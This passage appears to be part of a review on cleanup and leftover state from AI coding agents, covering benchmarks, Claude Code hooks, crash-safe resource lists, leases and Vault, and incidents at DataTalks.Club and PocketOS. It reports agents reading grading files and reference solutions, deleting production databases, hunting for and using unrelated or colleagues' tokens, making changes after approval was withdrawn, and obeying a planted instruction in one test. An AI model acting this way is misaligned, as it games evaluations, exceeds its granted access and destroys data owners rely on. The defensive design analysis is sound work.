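GPT-6-Sol is a partial exception. It identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed continuations that the researchers sampled, while three of the other agents each did so in at most 2 of 30. It still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so noticing a defect does not always lead to a working repair.

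These results make Gao and colleagues' explanation more plausible, because agents stopped once the tests passed even when they were asked to do more. The results don't establish what happened with the Pelican marker. Inherited code may also mislead an agent in ways that a freshly planted server fault does not.

They are also relevant to starting a new run to finish an interrupted agent's duties. Li and colleagues tested a harder version of this handover, in which the new agent had only the request and the state. It usually failed to work out what was missing. A list of the outstanding duties would probably help, although SWE-Residual did not test one. However, Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, in which additional context from a failed attempt could make the next agent perform worse.

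Most of the inherited material in SWE-Residual is faulty code rather than leftovers such as a forgotten credential. The 33 states in Terminal-Bench are closer to such leftovers, since they include installed software and running virtual machines. Li and colleagues do not separately measure how much those leftovers contributed to the drop.

### Lasting changes after failure, and after apparent success

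InfraBench and SWE-Residual mostly concern work that an agent leaves incomplete, but an agent can also leave errors in records that people rely on. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate old Windows programs through the screen by clicking and typing. The 28 workflows include adding a patient to a dental practice's records, setting up a payroll and exporting a report. Domain experts confirmed that 18 of the 28 represent real work.

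Each workflow has an initial state, a goal state and a validator. The test system starts a fresh virtual machine, takes a snapshot, runs the agent, and takes another snapshot when the agent finishes, gives up or reaches the 15-minute limit. When the task is to add a new patient, the validator compares the database before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes.

Reintjes and colleagues then combine whether the agent reported success with whether the validator accepts the result. They call a run atomic if the agent either completes the task correctly or fails and leaves the monitored state acceptable. The term comes from databases, where an atomic transaction takes effect completely or not at all. LegacyWorld only measures whether an agent achieves this property and, unlike a database, does not enforce it by rolling back bad entries.

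The next table gives the results with instructions written by experts. The counts follow from the published percentages, with one run per task.

| Agent | Correct result | Failed, state acceptable | Reported success, result invalid | Failed, unintended changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
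| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 was atomic in every run, but it completed only one of 28 tasks. An agent that does nothing would also leave the records intact, so atomicity is a useful measure only alongside the completion rate. Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks and got an invalid result in three. Whether that many invalid results is acceptable depends on the records, and for patient data it probably isn't.

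Failed runs left unintended changes in 5 of 168 cases, fewer than the 19 in which a run reported success with an invalid result. In one of those 19, an agent adding a patient returned a plausible record, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Such an error is likely to last because nobody has a reason to look for it.

Some of the 19 runs left no lasting error because the agent only returned a wrong value, such as the wrong patient identifier, without altering any record. The models are older than many of those in InfraBench, and Reintjes and colleagues caution against ranking them on one run per task.

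A second round used instructions that another model had written from a screen recording of an expert at work. With these instructions, correct results across the six agents fell from 78 to 53, while the number of runs that ended in an unacceptable state stayed about the same, at 22 compared with 24. Most of the additional failures left the state acceptable.

### What inspecting the final state can miss

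A validator detects changes only in the places it monitors. A LegacyWorld run can pass even if the agent alters a patient's record correctly but also changes an unmonitored setting. The duty to tell the database owner is harder to verify, since a verifier would have to check the owner's messages, and even a delivered message could be wrong or unclear.

The final state also gives little information about how the agent reached it. Gao and colleagues had a language model review the recorded commands from 515 attempts and kept 27 flagged commands out of 16,511. Three involved destructive actions on files, including deleting live copies of database data and wiping a machine to force it back into its cluster. Another 22 were attempts to access the grading material. One configuration ran the grading script and read the reward files, and another downloaded the published reference solution twice.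 The verifiers were therefore not always as hidden as intended, and Gao and colleagues left the affected scores in the results. The other commands cannot be assumed safe, because the logs are incomplete and the published findings do not show that the model reviewed every command.

An agent can cause damage before it begins the repair. In a task called DB WAL Recovery, the agent must recover data from a write-ahead log, a file in which a database records changes before merging them into its main file. If the agent opens the database before copying that log, the database software may process the log automatically and discard the pages the agent needs. This happened in at least one attempt by 13 of the 18 configurations. The verifier can detect that the data is missing, but only the command log shows that the agent lost it by opening the database to inspect it. Cleanup at the end of the run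 cannot restore the data unless the agent has a copy of the write-ahead log.

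## Cleanup run by the harness, and cleanup that deletes too much

A harness can start the cleanup itself instead of relying on the agent to remember it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can set this up with hooks. A hook is usually a short script, but it can also be a web request or a prompt to a model. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events that can trigger a hook, including the start of a session and a change of model.

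### Sending the agent back to finish

The Stop hook runs when the main agent finishes responding. For the schema change, it could be a script that queries the cloud provider for active keys. If key 17 is among them, the script exits with code 2 and prints a message such as "key 17 is still active". Claude Code then prevents the agent from stopping and passes it the message as the reason to continue. SubagentStop does the same for a helper agent that the main agent started, and TaskCompleted can stop an agent from marking an item on its task list as complete.

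An agent also finishes responding when it asks a question. If it asks the developer whether the new column may be empty, a simple Stop hook will send it back to revoke a key it still needs. Claude Code gives the hook lists of background tasks and scheduled wake-ups, which help distinguish a finished session from a paused one. If the agent started the tunnel as a background task, the first list should include it with its command line. But neither list shows that the agent is waiting for an answer.

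A hook can also keep sending the agent back to do something impossible, such as a revocation while the provider's service is down. To limit this, Claude Code signals to the hook when the agent is already continuing because of an earlier Stop hook, so that the script can let the agent stop. It also overrides the hook after eight consecutive continuations.

But the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that retries the revocation before each attempt to stop will never reach eight, so the limit only takes effect when an agent keeps replying without calling a tool. A cleanup hook therefore needs its own limit, after which it lets the agent stop and alerts a person.

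If a Stop hook's script crashes with the usual error code 1 or times out, Claude Code ignores the failure and lets the agent finish. For many other events, a developer can choose to block the action when the hook fails. That setting has no effect on Stop, SubagentStop or TaskCompleted because, as Anthropic points out, the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. This is reasonable, but it leaves a developer who mistypes the script's path with no completion check.

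The session transcript can't replace the provider's list of keys, because Claude Code writes the transcript file with a delay and the latest messages may be missing when the hook runs.

### Endings that skip the hooks

| How the run ends | Hook that runs | Can it keep the agent working? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes responding | Stop | Yes |
| The developer interrupts the agent | No Stop hook | No |
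| A model-service error ends the turn | StopFailure | No |
| The developer exits, clears or switches the session | SessionEnd | No |
| Someone kills the process, or the power fails | None | No |

An interruption leaves the session open, so the next chance to clean up comes when the developer closes it. The SessionEnd hook then has 1.5 seconds to run by default. That may be enough to revoke one key, but probably not to withdraw a staged change, close a tunnel, revoke the key and wait for confirmation. A developer can give the hook up to 60 seconds in its settings, or set a different limit through an environment variable.

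A SessionEnd hook can clean up before the work is finished, because it also runs when the developer switches to another session. If the developer comes back later, the hook may have already revoked a key the agent still needs. The hook receives the reason the session ended, so it could skip cleanup after a switch, but then the key stays active if the developer never returns.

No hook runs in the last case, because the Claude Code process that would start it is gone. A crash also prevents one of Claude Code's built-in cleanups. Some remote sessions work in a worktree, a separate working copy of the code, which Claude Code removes only if the session "ends without crashing" and it finds no unsaved work there.

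### A list that survives a crash

To make cleanup possible after a crash, the harness has to record each resource in a durable place, such as a file on disk, before creating it. When the harness next starts, a separate recovery program compares this list with what actually exists. For the temporary key, the sequence would be:

1. The harness chooses a name that nothing else uses, such as run-482-key-1, and writes "about to create run-482-key-1" to the list.
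2. Once the entry is safely on disk, the harness asks the provider for a key with that name.
3. When the provider answers, the harness adds the key's ID to the entry and marks it "created".
4. At cleanup, the harness asks the provider to revoke the key and, after the provider confirms this, marks the entry "revoked".

The recovery program's job depends on when the crash happened.

| Moment of the crash | Entry on the list | Key at the provider | What the recovery program does |
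|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harness writes the entry | None | None | Nothing |
| After the entry, before the call | "About to create" | None | Searches for the name, finds nothing and closes the entry |
| After the provider creates the key, before the harness records the answer | "About to create" | Active | Searches for the name, finds the key and revokes it |
| While the agent is using the key | "Created" | Active | Revokes the key |
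| After the revocation, before the harness records it | "Created" | Revoked | Repeats the revocation and closes the entry |

If the crash happens between the call and the confirmation, the list looks the same as if the harness had never made the call, and only the provider's records show the difference. The harness has to choose the name in advance because the provider's own ID comes in the response, which is lost in the crash. If a service doesn't let callers choose a name or attach a label, the recovery program can only look for keys created at about the right time and ask a person which one to revoke.

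If a harness wrote to the list only after the call, a crash between the two would leave an active key with no entry, and the recovery program would not look for it. An entry without a key only adds a search. The program shouldn't close such an entry after one search, though, since the request may still have been on its way when the harness crashed.

The last row shows why cleanup has to be idempotent. The list doesn't record whether the revocation went through, so the recovery program sends the request again. If the provider replies that no such key exists, the program must count that as success, or the entry will stay open forever. The recovery program can crash too, so any step may run three or four times.

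Recovery may also have to create new resources. Suppose the crash came after the harness revoked the key but before it withdrew the staged change. The recovery program needs a new key to reach the database, and that key needs its own entry before the program requests it.

The developer may have a second run open in another window, and the recovery program mustn't revoke a key that run is using. Each entry therefore needs the run's identity and a recent sign that it is still going, such as a time that its harness updates every minute. A key left by a crash also stays active until someone next starts the harness, which could be two weeks later. Running the recovery program on a schedule, on another machine, avoids that delay.

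A developer could build much of this from Claude Code's hooks. A PreToolUse hook, which runs before each tool call, could write the entry. The developer would have to set the hook to block the call if the write fails, since by default Claude Code makes the call anyway. A PostToolUse hook could then record the result as confirmation. If the developer presses Esc while that hook is running, Claude Code cancels it, so the confirmation can be missing even though nothing has crashed. The recovery program would treat this like a crash between the call and the confirmation.

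### Finalizers in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a group of machines, has a similar mechanism. It keeps a record, called an object, for each thing it manages. An object can carry finalizers, which are keys that each stand for a cleanup job. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* describes what happens when somebody deletes such an object:

1. Kubernetes adds the time of the request to the object and answers that it has accepted the request. It doesn't yet remove the object.
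2. A controller, a program that looks after objects of this type, notices the change and does the cleanup, such as deleting a related server.
3. The controller removes its finalizer from the object.
4. Once no finalizers are left, Kubernetes deletes the object.

The cleanup duty is stored in the object's record, outside the controller that has to carry it out. If the controller crashes halfway through, the object still exists with its finalizer when the controller restarts. Training notes from KodeKloud recommend adding the finalizer before creating any external resource and making the cleanup idempotent, so that crashes and retries are safe. The durable list uses the same order for the same reason.

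A finalizer normally contains no code. If nobody is running the right controller, the object stays in a "terminating" state indefinitely. An administrator can remove the finalizer by hand, but the Kubernetes documentation advises against this unless the administrator understands its purpose and has achieved it another way. Otherwise Kubernetes deletes the object while the external server keeps running.

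By contrast, Claude Code's limit on Stop hooks eventually lets the agent finish before the duty is done. For cleanup, waiting seems better where possible, because an administrator can see from a stuck object that something is unfinished. But waiting takes more compute for an agent, since every continuation runs the model again.

Finalizers can also prevent premature deletion. Kubernetes puts one on a storage volume while a program is using it, so if someone tries to delete the volume, Kubernetes waits until the program has stopped using it.

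### Cleanup with an incomplete view

The cleanup checks in InfraBench measured work left undone. Cleanup can also delete something people need, often because the program doing it can't detect what is there.

Claude Code's automatic cleanup of worktrees is a small example. Before removing a worktree, Claude Code uses git, a version-control system, to look for unsaved changes. Developers who use another version-control system can have hooks create and remove the worktrees, but git then finds no changes even if the directory contains unsaved work. Anthropic tells developers to check for such work in the removal hook, although the sample hook in the documentation deletes the directory without checking.

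Claude Code can also count a worktree as removed when its directory still exists, because it doesn't check the directory after the removal hook reports success.

### The DataTalks.Club database

In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club's course platform during a cleanup. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible for the database, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he published as alexeyondata.

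Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to configuration files and records the resources it manages in a state file. Claude had recommended keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

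Grigorev's account gives this sequence for the evening of 26 February:

1. At about 10 p.m., the agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to create infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
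3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent then announced that it would use the command "terraform destroy". It reasoned that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

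At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform's production infrastructure.

The destroy command deletes the resources listed in the state file. Before the swap, that file presumably listed the duplicates. Afterwards it listed the production system, so Terraform deleted that instead. The agent didn't distinguish the duplicates from the production system in its reasoning, because Terraform had created both. The agent's duty was to remove only what the run had created that evening, a much smaller set than everything ever created through Terraform. Any duplicates the agent hadn't yet deleted probably survived, since the old state file didn't include them.

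Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion of the database. Without the old state file, the destroy command could probably have deleted only the duplicates. The agent put the database at risk by installing that file, whose absence had caused the duplicates.

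A state file is a durable list of created resources, much like the one a harness could use after a crash. The incident shows that a recovery program that loads the wrong list will delete the wrong resources. One simple safeguard would be to compare each resource's creation time with the start of the run. The agent began deploying at about 10 p.m., so a resource that AWS had created before then could not be one of its duplicates.

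The deletion also removed the automated snapshots, which are saved copies of the database. To get faster help, Grigorev moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS costs. AWS staff found a snapshot that was not visible in his account and restored it 24 hours after the loss. One table in the database contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev says the incident was his fault and describes several new safeguards. He moved the state file to shared storage, which would have prevented the duplicates but would not have made the destroy command safe, because the shared setup still included the production database. Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS guards against that command more directly, though anyone with sufficient permissions can switch it off. Grigorev also made backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

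He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs every destructive action himself, so a person is now responsible for deletion. This should help if he reads the list of resources. Reading only the agent's explanation would not be enough, because he saw the one it gave on 26 February and found it convincing.

### Deleting only what the run created

The simplest way to limit a cleanup is to keep everything temporary in one place. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to audit solutions that have already passed a coding benchmark. The agent makes several copies of the code and runs tests on them, which produces many temporary files. Its instructions limit it to creating only the output directories the audit needs, and set aside a folder named "audit-work" for disposable copies and raw tool output. The folder's path includes the benchmark, task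 and attempt, which prevents mix-ups between tasks with similar names.

With this layout, a cleanup script can delete one folder without judging each file. Software that the agent installs on the host computer is outside that folder, and the instructions require the agent to record these installations so that others can repeat the audit. The same record could also be used to remove the software.

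Keys, databases and servers have no common folder. A label can take its place if the cloud provider allows one:

1. The harness attaches the run's identifier to each resource in the same call that creates it. If it used a second call, a crash between the two would leave an unlabelled resource.
2. At cleanup, the harness asks the provider for everything with that identifier and deletes only those resources.
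3. It repeats the search to check that they are gone.
4. It reports anything that remains and why, such as a database with deletion protection.

At DataTalks.Club, a label identifying that evening's run would have distinguished the duplicates from the production database. A label with only the project's name might not have been enough, because both came from the same Terraform setup and could have had the same label.

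Labels can also be wrong, for example if a colleague copies the settings of a temporary server, label included, to build a permanent one. Kubernetes uses labels to keep track of groups of objects, but it avoids this problem by using owner references to decide what to clean up. When a job starts several programs, each program's record also gets an owner reference to that particular job, and Kubernetes uses these references to choose what to remove if someone deletes the job.

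An agent's harness could get similar protection by deleting a resource only if it carries the run's label and appears on the durable list. The colleague's server would have the label but no entry on the list, so the harness would leave it alone and report it. This stricter rule will leave more behind, such as a snapshot that a cloud service may create automatically without a label or an entry.

Whether to leave such a resource in place depends on what it is. A forgotten database snapshot mostly costs money, while a wrongly deleted one may be impossible to recover, so the harness should ask before deleting a snapshot. An unidentified key is a security risk for as long as it works. If the provider can disable keys without deleting them, the harness could disable the key and alert its likely owner, who can turn it back on.

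### Saving the logs before deleting anything

Cleanup often destroys the evidence of what the agent did. If the agent ran its migration script on a temporary server, the script's log may exist only there. Once the harness deletes the server, nobody can tell whether the script failed halfway or which rows it changed. The message to the database owner may also depend on that log.

The harness should therefore copy the logs and the list of created resources to storage that the cleanup can't delete, and check that the copies are readable, before it removes the server. At DataTalks.Club, the snapshots disappeared with the database, but AWS's separate event record still showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m. AWS staff could also establish, from records that the destroy command hadn't removed, that the request had been to delete everything.

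Raw output can also be evidence. Yao and colleagues require their audit agent to support every claim with evidence others can check, such as a line in a coverage report, which shows which code the tests ran. But the instructions also class raw tool output as disposable. Anyone who empties the folder after reading the final report could delete the evidence for its findings, unless they saved the relevant files elsewhere.

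Saving logs doesn't have to delay the urgent part of a cleanup. Revoking a key ends the access, and the provider can still keep its record of when someone used the key. Stopping a server can end its activity while leaving its disk intact. If no remaining step needs the key or the server, the harness can revoke the key and stop the server first, then copy the logs, and delete the server last. A Kubernetes finalizer can enforce part of this order by keeping an object until a controller has copied its logs, but nobody can cancel the deletion once Kubernetes has accepted the request.

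The saved logs are also residual state. They may contain customers' data or even the temporary key, so the harness should remove secrets from the copy and restrict who can read it. The copy should also be deleted by a set date, and the storage service is better suited to this than the agent because that date may be months after the run ends.

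## Temporary credentials that expire without the agent

A leased key stops working at its time limit even if the agent, the harness and the developer's laptop all fail, whereas a recovery program can revoke a forgotten key only after something starts the program.

### The original lease

Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method in *Leases* for a different problem. Workstations on a network read files from a shared server and kept local copies to save time. The server had to prevent workstations from using old copies after somebody changed a file. But if it waited for every workstation to agree to a change, one crashed machine could block the change forever.

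"Leases: An Efficient Fault-Tolerant Mechanism for Distributed File Cache Consistency" defines a lease as a contract for "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In the paper's example, a workstation loads a document-formatting program with a 10-second lease. Five seconds later it can run its own copy without asking the server, but after ten seconds it has to check again. If somebody installs a new version while the lease is active, the server asks each leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change. The server therefore needs no message from a crashed workstation, which can delay the change by ten seconds at most.

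Expiry only works if the clocks are reasonably accurate. If the workstation's clock runs slow, it may keep using a file after the lease has expired on the server. Slow clocks are usually less of a risk with credentials, because the service that checks the key also checks the time. A slow clock on the agent's machine can't extend the agent's access, though it can make the harness renew the key too late.

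Gray and Cheriton also calculated how long a lease should be. If a workstation reads files R times per second and the lease lasts t seconds, one request to the server covers 1 + Rt reads. They measured 0.864 reads per second, so a 10-second lease cuts these requests to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10% of the number without leases. The server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. Longer leases would have reduced the load only slightly and made changes wait longer after a crash.

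### Vault: issue, renewal and revocation

Vault, a program made by the company HashiCorp, stores and issues credentials. It can create a database password or cloud key on request and attach a lease to it. For the schema change, the steps described in HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* would be:

1. The harness asks Vault for access. Vault creates the credential and returns it with a lease ID and a time limit.
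2. Before the limit, the harness asks for more time. Vault counts the new period from the moment of the request, so asking for five minutes when four remain gives five minutes, not nine. Vault may grant less than the harness asked for, so the harness has to read the reply.
3. When the lease expires, or somebody ends it early, Vault revokes the credential. If it is an AWS key, Vault deletes it from AWS.

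According to HashiCorp's *Manage dynamic credential leases*, renewals can extend a credential only up to a maximum total lifetime. An operator can also look up when Vault issued a credential, when it expires and when it was last renewed.

Revoking a Vault token also revokes every lease created with it. A harness could therefore use one Vault token per run and end all the run's leases with a single request. Vault also has a command that revokes every AWS key it has issued. This is useful after a break-in, but using it for routine cleanup would cut off everyone else's runs.

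The AWS key in HashiCorp's example stops working only when Vault has AWS delete it. If Vault gets no response from AWS, or is down when the lease expires, the key can keep working past its limit. Vault then has to retry, and if the retries keep failing, a person has to delete the key at AWS. An expired lease in Vault's records is therefore weaker evidence that the key has stopped working than its absence from AWS's list of active keys. Some credentials avoid this problem by carrying a signed end time, which the service checks at every use, so they expire without a deletion request. Ending one early is harder, because the service needs some way to detect that it has been revoked.

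A credential can also expire when a job ends instead of at a fixed time. A build service, which tests and packages software when developers change the code, starts and ends each job itself, so it can issue a token at the start and revoke it at the end. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists task completion and workflow cancellation among the events that should trigger revocation of an agent's credentials. This works as long as the system that revokes the token is still running when the job ends. A harness on the developer's laptop may crash along with the agent, so the tokens it issues need a time limit too.

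Spring Cloud Vault, a library that connects Java applications to Vault, combines the two methods. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* explains that the library renews each lease just before it expires and revokes it when the application shuts down. A crash can prevent the revocation, but the lease still expires because the crash also stops the renewals.

### A crash at minute 12

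Suppose the schema change takes 20 minutes, and the harness and agent both crash at minute 12. The table shows how long the key stays usable after the crash under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the key stops working | Exposure after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent deletes the key | When somebody finds it | No limit |
| Fixed 60-minute key | Minute 60 | 48 minutes |
| 5-minute lease, renewed by the harness every 3 minutes | Between minutes 14 and 17 | 2 to 5 minutes |

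The harness renews the lease at minutes 3, 6 and 9, and the next renewal is due at minute 12. If that renewal succeeds just before the crash, the key works until minute 17. Otherwise, it expires at minute 14, five minutes after the last renewal.

A lease of L minutes that is renewed every r minutes stays valid for between L − r and L minutes after a crash, whenever the crash happens. A fixed key stays valid for longer the earlier the crash happens. For example, a 60-minute key would have 59 minutes left after a crash at minute 1.

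The lease also helps if the agent finishes at minute 20 and forgets to revoke the key. A fixed key would work for another 40 minutes. If the harness stops renewing the lease when the run ends, the leased key expires at minute 23, five minutes after its last renewal at minute 18. But if the agent hangs and a background process keeps renewing the lease, the key stays active until it reaches its maximum lifetime. With a 60-minute maximum, a key whose agent hangs at minute 12 stays active for another 48 minutes, the same as a fixed key.

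An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs while the run is still going. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting, at each step, the permissions that still work but that no remaining step needs. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, with permissions that last for the whole task. The permission to read is unnecessary during the second step, and the permissions to read and to change settings are both unnecessary during the third, so the total is three.

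Yu and colleagues replayed 12 scripted workflows. The average total was 13 when permissions lasted until the end, whether the agent received them all at the start or one at a time, and zero when each permission expired with its step. The zero follows from the test's design, because the researchers gave the system exact information about what each step needed, which a real harness would have to work out.

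They also let a small model, Qwen2 7B, choose the tool calls in a simulated email task. After the agent had sent the required message, it encountered a planted instruction to send a second one to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with permissions that expired after each step. The test covered only one workflow and one model, but it shows that expiry can stop a harmful action even while the agent is still running.

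### Renewals that come late

In the 20-minute task, the harness has two minutes to recover if a renewal fails. Suppose Vault is unreachable from minute 12 to minute 15. The lease from minute 9 ends at minute 14, and the database rejects the agent's next call. The same happens if the developer closes the laptop for ten minutes and the harness sleeps. The schema change may then be half finished, and the agent needs a new key to complete it or roll it back.

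A ten-minute lease renewed every three minutes would tolerate a seven-minute renewal delay, but would leave up to ten minutes of exposure after a crash. If the renewal interval stays the same, each extra minute of delay tolerated adds a minute to the maximum exposure.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, measured how much work is lost when a permission expires too soon. One service issued each permission for a single exact change, and a second service accepted it only once, before it expired. Sixteen workers in one desktop program each tried to change a different item. Almost none of the changes went through when permissions lasted 100 milliseconds, about 98.6% did when they lasted one second, and all did when they lasted ten seconds.

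The network caused little of the delay. The median time between receiving and using a permission was 342 milliseconds, while the requests to the two services took about 41 and 32 milliseconds. When Santos-Grueiro ran each worker as a separate process on a cloud machine, the wait fell to about 21 milliseconds, and 95.5% of changes succeeded within the 100-millisecond limit. A time limit therefore has to allow for delays in the program that holds the permission. An agent can wait much longer than these workers. If it waits 40 minutes for a test to run, it can't make a renewal call during that time, which is a good reason to have the harness renew the lease separately from the agent's loop.

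Replacing an expired credential can also cause an agent to repeat an action. If a payment goes through but the harness crashes before it receives the reply, the next run may get a fresh token and pay again. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. It can happen even if each token works only once, because the second payment uses a different token. They propose that the issuer keep a durable record of the approved action and how many more times it may happen. The service that makes the payment must also be idempotent.

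A temporary credential gives little protection if a permanent one is stored nearby, because an agent that loses its access may look for another credential. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describe an agent that had to upload code after GitHub had revoked its token, and searched the machine's credential files. In another example, an agent found a colleague's token in a handover note and copied it into its own settings before reconsidering.

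### The PocketOS token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026.

PocketOS founder Jer Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It then searched for a token that would let it delete the volume.

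Crane says the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line tool, and did not know it could also delete volumes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine. He adds that it was long-lived and had account scope, the broadest scope, covering everything in every workspace the account belongs to.

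The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds. The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered all the data after Crane had published his account.

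Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to a workspace or a project existed, but concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the choice clear. A project token might not have prevented the deletion anyway, because the limits, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works but don't separate permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume.

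An expiry date could have helped more. If the token had stopped working once Crane finished with the domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion request, although the agent might have kept searching. Neither account gives the token's age, so it isn't clear how soon it would have needed to expire. Railway already offered agents a connection that used short-lived tokens and stored none on disk, but the agent bypassed it by using the old token to call Railway's API directly.

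A person, not an agent, left this token behind. The available counts also cover exposed keys in general, so they do not measure how often agents leave keys active after a task. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in publicly posted configuration files for MCP, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 still worked. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. These figures suggest that agents often run where long-lived credentials are present. To measure what agents themselves leave behind, researchers could record every key issued during a run and check with the provider whether each still works an hour after the run ends.

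For now, much of this cleanup is manual. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, an AI company, advises giving each agent its own key, which staff can revoke at the provider when they retire the agent. Greene has also used a broker that obtains access for agents without showing them the credentials, so the agents have no keys to delete afterwards.

### What is left after access ends

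Revoking the PocketOS token ten seconds after the agent used it would not have brought the volume back, because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately. Volumes deleted through Railway's website were already kept for 48 hours. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee had told another customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the API would also keep deleted volumes for 48 hours.

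Many other things an agent creates with a temporary key can remain after the key expires. Suppose the agent in the schema example used its key to create the following before the key expired.

| Created with the key | After the key expires | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| A test account in the database | The account still accepts its own password | The database owner deletes the account |
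| A file containing a copy of the orders | Anyone with access to the file can still read it | The storage service deletes it on a set date |
| A second key | It works until it expires or somebody revokes it | The provider revokes it |
| A job that runs every night | It may keep running under its own credentials | The scheduling service removes it |

Some systems can revoke the second key automatically. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a design in which a broker issues all tokens, and revoking one also revokes the tokens derived from it. Vault's leases work similarly. But if the agent uses a leased AWS key to create another key directly at AWS, Vault has no lease for the new one.

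Revocation can also come too late to stop work that another service has accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that makes a reservation and puts a job in a queue. An operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has ended. But the job is still in the queue, and another program can pick it up and complete the reservation. In one of their scripted tests, ending the authority at its source did not stop a job already scheduled. In two others, the receiving service also refused further work under the old authority, and the job was blocked.

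The receiving service therefore has to check the permission when it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro tested agents with a service that didn't. Their instructions were to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the owner then withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions during the task. When the agents weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. When they were notified, the numbers fell to one and zero. A notice can still arrive after the agent has sent its request, so the service has to check even if the agent is careful.

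That check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a short-lived, single-use permission, which the second uses up as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the permission is issued, the permission still works until it expires, as a lease does. A shorter time limit makes such late changes less likely but doesn't undo any already made.

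## Runs that are cancelled or time out

Stopping a run may not stop the work it has started. Suppose the agent in the schema example is emailing the database owner to say that the new column is live. The developer notices that the email names the wrong table and presses stop while the email tool is still preparing an attachment.

| Time | Developer's screen | Email tool | Owner's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
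| 10:00:00 | "Sending email" | Starts on a worker thread | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:02 | The developer presses stop and sees "Run cancelled" | Still preparing the attachment | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:05 | "Run cancelled" | Hands the email to the mail service | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:06 | "Run cancelled" | Returns a result that nobody reads | The email arrives |

The harness runs the email tool in its own thread, a line of work that runs alongside others inside the same program, so that a slow tool doesn't hold up everything else. At 10:00:02 the harness stops waiting for that thread, but the thread keeps running and sends the email. The email is an orphaned effect, meaning a side effect that happens after the harness has reported the run as cancelled or timed out. A time limit can cause one in the same way as a developer's cancellation.

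The late email also means that the owner now needs a correction, but the developer has no reason to send one because the screen shows the run as cancelled.

### Six frameworks after a stop

Developers often build harnesses from agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop, the tool calls and controls such as cancellation. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for late effects. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who also built the remedy it proposes.

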